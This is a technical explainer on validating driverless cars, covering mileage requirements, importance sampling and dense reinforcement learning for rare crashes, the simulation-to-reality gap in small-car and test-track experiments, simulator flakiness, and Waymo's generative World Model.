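Adaptive stress testing finds a likely way for a system to fail, but a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars also needs to know how often they crash. The most direct way to find out is to drive them on public roads and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

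That requirement is the best case, and it grows if the cars cause deaths during the test or the tester wants to show that they are safer than human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
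| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in 15 months. But developers change their software in that time, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The human benchmark has also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

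A simulator can run many cars at once, but nearly all miles simulated in ordinary traffic are as uneventful as real ones. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made dangerous manoeuvres by other cars much more frequent and corrected the crash count to account for the increase.

### Counting each crash as a fraction of one

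The correction is called importance sampling. Let x be everything that happens in one simulated run, p(x) its probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. After n runs in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. If the altered traffic makes a certain crash 1,000 times as frequent, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a crash. On average this gives the right answer, because

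$$\sum_x q(x)\,I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \mu,$$

provided that q is above zero for every crash that could happen in normal traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calculates p(x) by multiplying the probability of the starting position by the probability of each move the other drivers make. Anything the testers leave unaltered, including the behaviour of the car under test, appears in both p and q and cancels in the weight p(x)/q(x), so they can calculate the weight without knowing how that car works.

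Suppose another driver normally cuts in with probability 0.001 and then brakes sharply with probability 0.01, and the testers raise these to 0.1 and 0.5. A run with both moves has a weight of (0.001/0.1) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0002. If the driver cuts in but doesn't brake sharply, the weight is (0.001/0.1) × (0.99/0.5), or about 0.02. A crash in a run without sharp braking therefore adds 99 times as much to the total as a crash in a run with both moves.

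To see how much testing this can save, suppose that one ordinary run in a million ends in a crash and that the tester wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 30%. The number of ordinary runs needed is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{0.3}\right)^2 \frac{1-\mu}{\mu} \approx 43 \text{ million}.$$

Kalra and Paddock used nearly the same formula for the second row of their results. Suppose that 10% of runs in the altered traffic end in a crash, and that each crash has the same weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Replacing μ with 0.1 in the formula shows that about 380 runs are needed. If 38 of them end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million, with about 110,000 times less testing than in unaltered traffic.

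Testers can also use simulation to measure how often near misses happen. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often the time to collision falls below a safety threshold. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they take fewer runs to measure, but to estimate the crash rate from them, a tester has to know how many near misses there are for each crash. Similarly, turning a crash rate into a death rate requires a model of how severe the crashes are.

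### Choosing which moves to make more frequent

The saving is greatest when all crashes have equal weights. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the probabilities that would achieve this. If another driver in situation s normally makes move a with probability φ(a|s), and the move leads to a crash with probability Q(s, a), the best probability to use in the test is

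$$\psi(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \varphi(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b)}.$$

With made-up values for a car just ahead of the one under test, this gives:

| Move | Normal probability | Chance that it leads to a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Brakes gently | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.0011 |

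Hard braking becomes about 900 times as frequent. Q depends on how the car under test reacts, which is what testers are trying to find out, so they calculate Q for a stand-in, a simple driving model whose reactions they can compute.

Testers also have to limit how many moves they alter, because the weights multiply. If altering one move raises the average squared weight by 10%, altering 100 independent moves multiplies it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and the estimate becomes very noisy. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain that this is why most earlier tests with importance sampling covered only short scenes with few vehicles. The method that Yang and colleagues build on alters only critical moves at critical moments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* alters the behaviour of only one other car.

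### What "dense" means

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that choose the dangerous manoeuvres. A network chooses moves in simulated traffic and receives a reward based on the outcome. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make rewarding moves more likely. It estimates the direction of each adjustment, the gradient, by averaging over many moments of driving. But few of these moments affect whether a crash happens, and the rest add only noise to the average.

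Dense reinforcement learning deletes the moments when no other car is close enough to pose a danger from the training data and joins up the rest. For example, a 20-second run might contain 200 decisions, with another car dangerously close only for the last five. The network would then learn from just those five decisions and the crash or escape that followed. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a driver running a red light as an example of what is kept.

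Liu and Feng show why deleting the ordinary moments can help. Let X be the amount that one moment contributes to the gradient, and ρ the share of moments that are critical. If the ordinary moments contribute zero on average, replacing their contributions with zeros leaves the average of X unchanged. If X² is also about as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one moment in a million is critical. Liu and Feng expect the condition on X² to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random, so the advantage may shrink later.

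The benefit depends on identifying the critical moments correctly. The network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, so keeping only the crashes would not work. Misidentifying critical moments makes the training worse, but it need not bias the estimated crash rate, because the testers calculate each weight from the probabilities that the trained network used.

### A real car in virtual traffic

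Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the artificial city streets of Mcity in nearby Ann Arbor. The other vehicles were simulated, so the car could "crash" into them without damage. The team reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Michigan Engineering's article gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but its text puts the possible reduction in test miles at 99.99%, a factor of 10,000.

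Checking such an estimate against ordinary sampling is impractical on a track, because 43 million runs of 20 seconds each would take 27 years without a break. Yang and colleagues made the comparison in simulation. Their study is not an independent replication, because Feng co-wrote it and it builds its traffic with code from the Michigan group. It also uses a simpler form of dense reinforcement learning, which stores its values in a table instead of a neural network.

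In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the car under test is about to pass two others, and the nearer one may itself overtake the slower one in front. Each run lasts up to 20 seconds, with up to 402 accelerations by the other two cars. The team tested three driving programs: a standard formula for following other cars, the same formula with different settings, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To generate dangerous traffic, they used three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. They first gave the stand-ins equal influence, then tuned the mixture to each program. The table shows the average number of runs needed for an interval of plus or minus 30%.

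| Program under test | Ordinary traffic | Equal mixture | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 123 million | 4.46 million (28 times fewer) | 2.78 million (44 times) |
| Formula with different settings | 70.1 million | 1.94 million (36 times) | 1.52 million (46 times) |
| Neural network | 157 million | 5.74 million (27 times) | 3.67 million (43 times) |

For all three programs, both mixtures gave the same crash rate as ordinary sampling, which is good evidence that the weights work when the altered traffic covers the dangerous situations. Tuning took only 35,000 to 49,000 more runs.

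The savings were far below the factor of 1,000 or more in the 2023 study. They were modest even for the standard formula, although one of the stand-ins was an exact copy of it and made up 95% of the tuned mixture. A tester therefore can't assume that an acceleration factor measured on one car and one kind of road will apply to a different car or kind of road.

### When the estimate misses a kind of crash

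Yang and colleagues also tested the standard formula in traffic designed around the cautious stand-in alone, and this time the estimate never reached the rate found by ordinary sampling. The cautious stand-in avoids crashing in some situations where the standard formula crashes, so the altered traffic rarely created those situations. The team could see the error only because they had also run the ordinary simulation. A tester who uses importance sampling because ordinary runs take too long would have no ordinary result to compare the estimate with.

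A wrong estimate of the crash rate can look convincing. Suppose, for example, that the true rate is one in a million and that two kinds of crash each account for half of it. The altered traffic produces the first kind in 10% of runs, each with a weight of 0.000005. The stand-in handles the second kind well, so that crash occurs in only one run in 100,000, with a weight of 0.05.

After 400 runs, there is a 99.6% chance that no crash of the second kind has occurred. In that case, the tester has seen about 40 crashes with equal weights and reports a rate of 0.5 per million, plus or minus 30%. The true rate of one per million is well outside this interval. In the other 0.4% of cases, a single crash of the second kind adds 0.05/400 to the estimate, raising it to about 125 per million. The estimate is unbiased, since these results average out to the true rate, but almost every tester who ran the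 experiment would report half that rate. An accurate interval would take about a million runs.

Mixing in some normal driving keeps every crash possible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* takes a weighted average of normal and dangerous behaviour. If normal behaviour makes up 10% of the mixture, every normal move keeps at least a tenth of its usual probability. However, a crash that the stand-in never has may come up less often than in ordinary traffic.

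Using several different stand-ins gives better protection, but Yang and colleagues' proof that their learning method converges assumes that the stand-ins together cover every situation dangerous for the car under test. Nobody can confirm this for a commercial car whose software is secret.

Making all the traffic aggressive can also miss some crashes. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws the surrounding drivers' settings from aggressive ranges, then converts the results to a crash rate for normal traffic. If some crashes happen only with hesitant drivers, whose settings lie outside those ranges, the test will never produce them, and weighting the results cannot add them to the estimated rate.

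### Where the normal probabilities come from

The weights convert the results into crash rates for the testers' model of normal traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If drivers in the model cut in half as often as real drivers do, the estimated rate of crashes that begin with a cut-in will be half the true rate, and more runs won't correct it. If a crash takes three such moves and the model halves the probability of each, the estimate will be an eighth of the true rate.

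Testers build traffic models from recordings of real driving, which contain few dangerous moves. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings often contain only typical behaviour, so they estimated the probability of rare events using a theory of how people make decisions with limited information and attention. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour can have a probability of about one in a million, so a tiny absolute error matters. A model that gives two in a million will match the recordings almost equally well but double the resulting crashes.

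*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that its own traffic model produces realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types.

Crash statistics can help to correct a model built from recordings. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adds human errors to the simulated drivers, each with a probability pᵢ. It assumes that the frequency of each crash type k is proportional to these probabilities,

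$$f_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\,p_i,$$

where A, taken from studies of what causes crashes, gives the contribution of each error to each type. It then chooses the probabilities that bring the simulated frequencies closest to the real ones.

The paper calls the assumption simplifying but necessary. It is reasonable when one error is enough to cause a crash. But if a crash requires two drivers to be distracted at once, doubling the probability of distraction makes such crashes four times as frequent, while the formula predicts that they only double.

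Human crash statistics are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated 382 once unreported ones are included, so the choice of figure can change the result by a factor of two. A model that matches human crashes may also give the wrong rate for a driverless car, which may crash in different situations. If the car brakes more abruptly than people do, its crash rate will depend heavily on how closely other drivers follow, and a model could get following distances wrong while still matching the overall number of human crashes.

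*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often different situations occur. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that happened in similar surroundings and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles, which should make the simulated crashes more realistic. To calculate a crash rate, testers would still need to know how often drivers met the same situations without crashing, which crash records alone don't show.

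## Do failures in a driving simulator occur on a real vehicle?

Weighting simulated runs can correct for traffic that is more dangerous than normal, but not for a simulated car that sees, steers or brakes differently from the real one. Such differences make up the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways the gap can lead to a wrong verdict. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the system passes tests it would fail on the road. One that adds difficulties not found on the road causes false alarms. A false alarm is a fault in the test, like an altered digit that no longer shows its original number, but engineers may spend weeks looking for the fault in the system.

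| | Fails on the real vehicle | Passes on the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Real failure found | False alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | False confidence | Correct pass |

Testers can't tell from simulated results alone which column of the table a test belongs in, so they have to repeat some of the tests on a real vehicle.

### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied this question with a Donkey Car, a small indoor vehicle with a camera and a sensor that measures distances of up to five metres. They built a digital twin (a simulated copy of the car and its track) and compared four settings.

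- **Software simulation:** the simulator supplies the car, the track and the sensor readings.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real car drives around the room, but the driving system receives simulated sensor readings. Motion-capture cameras follow the car, and the simulator moves the twin to match.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its own sensors, and the simulator inserts virtual objects into their readings.
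- **Real world:** the car, the obstacles and the sensor readings are all real.

The team tested two driving systems. In the end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands. The network had learned from nearly 180,000 images recorded over 50 laps of real driving in one room. The modular system has separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning a path and following it. It detects obstacles with the distance sensor and does not use the camera.

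The easy scenario had two obstacles on straight parts of the track. The hard scenario had one obstacle on a bend and another just after the bend. A third scenario took place in a different room, with a new track, floor colour and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table shows the number of failures.

| System and scenario | Real world | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
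|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Within each row, every run in software simulation had the same verdict, so it doesn't matter how they are paired with the real runs. The 29 pairs divide as follows.

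| | Fails in the real world | Passes in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in software simulation** | 0 | 5 |
| **Passes in software simulation** | 7 | 17 |

None of the five simulated failures occurred on the real car, and none of the seven real failures occurred in the simulation. The 29 pairs come from repeating six situations, so they are weaker evidence than 29 different situations would be. The simulation was wrong at least once in three of the six.

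Mixed reality had as many failures as the real world in every row. The match at four out of eight is partly luck, since even two identical cars that each failed half the time would have equal counts over eight runs only about 20% of the time. The location of the modular system's failure is better evidence that mixed reality resembles the real world. The system hit an obstacle at the same place in both settings, but failed at a different obstacle in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs.

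### Steering, seeing and the source of the failures

The actuation gap is the difference between how the real and simulated cars respond to the same commands. The values below combine the real car's measurements with the published differences.

| Measurement | Real car | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.61 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Turning radius, left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m | 1.79 m |
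| Turning radius, right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m | 1.14 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m | 0.23 m |
| Difference from real path, sharp turn | – | 0.38 m | 0.01 m |

The real car turned more widely to the left than to the right, while its twin turned equally tightly in both directions. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing reproduced the steering almost perfectly, as expected when the same physical car does the steering, but its braking distance was further off than the simulation's. The speeds need some caution, because Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one in this three-second test, which it could not have done at less than a third of the real car's speed.

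The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. On a scale where 1 means identical images, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real camera's pictures, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The high score is unsurprising because most of a mixed-reality picture comes from the real camera. The average error in the distance readings was about 10 centimetres in simulation and less than 4 in mixed reality. The virtual obstacles did not always line up with real ones. To measure the alignment, the team drew a box around each virtual obstacle and its real counterpart, then divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. The result was 0.81 for a single obstacle 40 centimetres away, but only 0.29 for a pair at 160 centimetres.

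To find out which gap caused the modular system's failures, the team repeated the hard scenario and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the average distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The car had therefore been failing because it detected obstacles badly. This problem had not appeared in simulation because the simulated distance readings were unrealistically clean.

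The end-to-end network has no separate detection stage to bypass, but comparing the settings serves much the same purpose. Vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests both use the real car but differ in the sensor readings. In the hard scenario, the network failed all five runs with fully simulated images and none with mixed ones. The simulated images evidently differed enough from its training images to make it drive off the track.

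In the new room the error was reversed, and the network passed in simulation but failed on the real car, probably because it had never seen that background. Lambertenghi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the change of surroundings. The same simulator was too hard for the network in one room and too easy in another, so a tester could not have corrected for the error by assuming that simulation is always too hard or always too easy.

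### What a small indoor car can show

The experiment shows that both kinds of error can happen even when a team has carefully simulated one car on one small track, but not how often they happen with full-size cars. The researchers note that a small car may not reproduce the effects of suspension and weight distribution, and that their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the gap. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, though to a different degree.

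Some simulator errors matter more at full size. The Donkey Car stopped within 18 centimetres from about 0.4 metres per second. A car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If the simulator overestimates tyre grip by a tenth, the real car will need about a metre and a half more, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Only one of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

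### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They scanned part of a test track in Concord, California, and built a simulated copy of it. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on.

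They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for defining a whole family of situations and the probability of each. The program fixes where the car and the pedestrian start and leaves three numbers open:

```
with startDelay (7, 15)
with walkDistance (4, 7)
with hesitateTime (1, 3)
```

Each pair of brackets gives a range in which every value is equally likely. In one test, the pedestrian set off after 10.5 seconds, walked 4.5 metres and hesitated for 2.7 seconds. The computer can produce any number of such tests by drawing new values, and the tester can change them all by editing one line.

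The oracle was also a formal rule, which said that the centres of the car and the pedestrian must always stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The score for a run is

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2.5,$$

where d(t) is the distance in metres at time t. A negative score is a failure, and a small positive one is a narrow escape. In simulation, the test described above had a minimum distance of 2.23 metres and so scored −0.27.

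About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. The team chose seven of the 1,294 cases to repeat on the track with a moving dummy: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They ran each case two to five times.

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
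| Safe, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the real vehicle, and 14 of the 15 safe runs were also safe. One of the unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. The others were not all near-collisions, because the rule measures distance from the car's centre, so a pedestrian standing a metre and a half from the side of the car can break it.

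Simulation was useful for choosing the cases. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Seven cases drawn at random would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one of the simulated failures.

The results provide much less evidence about false confidence. Only five of the safe runs came from cases far from any failure. None of those five failed, but even if they were independent, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Even a small rate would matter, because the simulator passed roughly 1,270 cases. If 1% of those would have failed on the track, the simulator missed about 13 failures. That is close to the 16 or so real failures that its roughly 26 unsafe cases would have yielded at the rate seen on the track.

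Results for the same case also varied widely between track runs. In one case, the minimum distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the three track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

To separate such timing errors from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the dummy's actual movements. They used the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation in space or time, to compare the car's paths. A path scores 1 if it is one metre off at a single point or one second late throughout. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from one another by 1 to 4. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to suggest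 track tests, but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

The researchers also replayed the recordings to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to the planning software, which kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In the collision, the car had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. Planning software can switch back and forth in simulation too, which may be why failures carried over here but not in the small-car experiment, where the problem was in the sensor readings.

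### Recorded images, second simulators and repeated runs

Offline tests, which run the network on separate images, cost less than closed-loop tests but miss many of the violations that Ul Haq and colleagues found in simulation. The usual measure of error helps to explain why. For n images with correct steering angles θᵢ and predicted angles θ̂ᵢ, the mean absolute error is

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat\theta_i|.$$

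A network that steers one degree too far left on every image has an error of one degree, and so does a network that alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right. On the road, the first network could let the car drift out of its lane, while the second would make it wobble slightly around the correct course.

The team's simulations took around 350 hours, so a reliable shortcut would have been valuable. The comparison shows which failures image tests miss relative to closed-loop simulation. Because both kinds of test used output from the same simulator, PreScan, it doesn't show which failures on a real car either would miss.

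A different simulator may give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, a 2020 replication study, ran the same search for failures of a driver-assistance system in PreScan and in another commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. Of the three scores the search used to judge how dangerous a test was, two were largely consistent between the simulators and the third often differed. The researchers suspect that results would agree better if the scores did not depend on particular simulated sensors. That would make the search more repeatable, but sensor readings determined the verdicts in the small-car experiment, so two simulators could agree only because the score left out readings that affect the verdict.

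*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs searches in two simulators and prioritizes tests on which they agree. This should remove some false alarms caused by the quirks of one simulator. It won't help with errors the simulators share, just as DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all its networks make. If both simulators had supplied unrealistically clean distance readings, for example, both would have passed the modular system in the hard scenario.

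Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on another. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that this happened with between 1% and 5% of its tests, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially inconsistent, because of bugs and the software that draws the images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other sources of variation, including rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, and communication delays. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so the differences between their repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to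 the simulator.

Random variation can look like a reality gap. Suppose a scenario ends in a crash 30% of the time, both on the road and in a perfect simulator. If a tester runs it once in each, there is a 42% chance that the verdicts will disagree. The tester would have to run the simulation nine times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Comparing failure rates over several runs is therefore better than comparing single verdicts. However, repetition doesn't correct a systematic error. For example, the small car's twin passed the hard scenario eight times out of eight with the modular system.

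Some researchers discard tests that give inconsistent verdicts, as the 2022 study did when it built a dataset. This makes sense if the aim is reliable labels. But a test can also be inconsistent because it lies close to the boundary between passing and failing, or because the driving software overreacts to tiny changes, and a developer would want to know about both.

### Why more realistic images may leave the verdict unchanged

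Most research on the reality gap tries to reduce it, including 179 (76%) of the 235 studies in the 2026 review. Of these 179, 41 use generative models to make images or scenes more lifelike, which can extend to generating whole driving worlds. The review sorts measurements into four families: sensor readings and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three from all four. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes, compared with 107 that report sensor and perception measurements.

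A study that measures only how similar simulated and real images are can't show whether the car would have driven differently. A study that measures several things has the same limitation unless it also shows that one affects another, and the review could not determine how many studies do this. The review covers peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out any comparisons that car companies have not published.

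Better images correct a verdict only if they change what the system detects, and that changes the car's driving enough to turn a failed test into a pass or a pass into a failure. In the small-car experiment, replacing simulated images with mixed ones corrected the verdict on the end-to-end network in the hard scenario. Replacing the simulated car with the real one made the steering almost exact, but the network still failed every run. Better camera images would have made no difference to the modular system, which doesn't use the camera.

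Similarity scores can also give too little weight to the part of an image that matters. In a picture of a million pixels, a distant pedestrian may take up 500. A simulator could score very well by reproducing the surroundings accurately, even if it drew the pedestrian in a way that the detector fails to recognise.

Differences in timing can also make a simulator give the wrong result, even if its images are perfect. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The real car takes 1.05 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. It covers 15.75 metres before braking and needs another 15 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. If the driving software runs a tenth of a second faster on the simulation computer, the simulated car stops 75 centimetres short of the pedestrian. Fremont and colleagues list such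 differences in computer hardware among the possible causes of the gap they found.

Two errors can also cancel out. If the simulated car in this example also had weak brakes, and slowed by only 6.8 metres per second every second, it would need about 16.5 metres to stop after it began braking. It would then hit the pedestrian, as the real car would, but only because the weak brakes offset the timing error. If a developer corrected the brakes but not the timing, the simulator would be more realistic, but it would wrongly show the car stopping in time. Testers therefore need to repeat the comparison with real runs after improving a simulator, since its earlier agreement may have depended on the error they removed.

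## How the Waymo World Model generates driving scenes

Testers can compare a simulator with reality only in situations that they can stage or have recorded. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator meant to go beyond those situations. It is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record, even in scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

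A simulator reconstructed from driving logs contains only situations the fleet has encountered. By the time of the announcement, Waymo cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would come up about twice in that distance, and the two recordings would show it in only two places, each from the path the car took.

### Camera and lidar data from a video model

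The World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict a tornado even though no Waymo car has recorded one. Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so Waymo trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar readings in the format of its own sensors.

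Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, and the model generates the views from the new route. They can change the layout of the scene, including the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. Or they can type a description to change the weather or time of day, or to create a whole scene.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because it starts from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't measure distance or record what is behind the car, so the model has to generate the lidar readings and the missing views.

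Waymo says that quality is harder to keep stable as a simulation goes on, and it has built a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes. If each second had a 1% chance of an error that matters, such as a parked car vanishing, about 5% of five-second tests and about 45% of one-minute tests would contain such an error.

### One recorded drive, changed twice

Waymo gives the example of asking whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Suppose the car met an oncoming van on a narrow stretch of road and stopped to let it through. The log records the van passing a stationary car.

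An engineer now changes the action so that the car drives on. After a few seconds it is 20 metres beyond where the real car waited, and the log has no images from there. One existing method, 3D Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a scene from many small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. It works well near the original route, but surfaces that no camera saw are missing. The World Model generates plausible versions of those surfaces.

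The simulation also has to supply the van's reaction, which nobody recorded. Suppose the van is 30 metres from the narrow stretch and the car needs five seconds to clear it. At a steady 5 metres per second, the van arrives after six seconds, one second after the car has cleared the stretch. If the driver speeds up to 7 metres per second, the van arrives after 4.3 seconds, while the car is still in the stretch. The answer to the engineer's question therefore depends on how the simulated van behaves, however good the images are.

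Next, the engineer types a request for snow. The model generates a snow-covered version of the street, with matching lidar readings. Snow also makes the road slippery, so a car that can stop from 5 metres per second within 2 metres on a dry road might need more than 6 metres. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention tyre grip. If the simulated car still brakes as it would on a dry road, the test shows whether the software can perceive its surroundings in snow, but little about whether it can drive on a slippery road.

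### What Waymo has shown and what it claims

Waymo published videos and interactive lidar scenes showing that the model can produce convincing camera and lidar data for a wide range of scenes, follow a changed route and alter the weather. However, Waymo chose the examples and did not report how often the model produces bad ones.

Waymo's announcement gives no measurements to support its larger claims, which are that the simulations are highly realistic, stay consistent where reconstruction methods break down, and prepare the driving software for rare events. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that there were no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported none either.

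Waymo could measure the model's accuracy on ordinary driving with data it already has. It could set aside some real drives, have the model generate the same scenes from their layouts, and check whether the driving software brakes and steers at the same moments in both. Agreement would be good evidence that the model simulates city traffic accurately, but much weaker evidence that it does so for tornadoes.

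### Checking a generated flood

Suppose a company has recordings of ten flooded roads, and its software behaves the same way in all ten simulated copies as it did on the road. If the ten are independent, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 26% of floods, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 recordings without a mismatch. Recordings used to train the model don't count, because the model may have learned to reproduce them.

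Simulated lidar readings are a particular concern in flood scenes. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so a real sensor may receive few readings from the surface, or misleading ones. Genie 3 learned what floods look like from videos that contain no lidar data. The Waymo World Model therefore has to infer the readings from lidar recorded elsewhere, and a person would struggle to tell by looking at them whether they were right.

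There is also no obvious oracle. Someone can measure the depth of a real flood, but a generated flood may have no definite depth. Ten centimetres of muddy water can look the same as fifty, though a car should probably cross at ten and stop at fifty. A tester could require the car to stop for any water of unknown depth, but that would include puddles.

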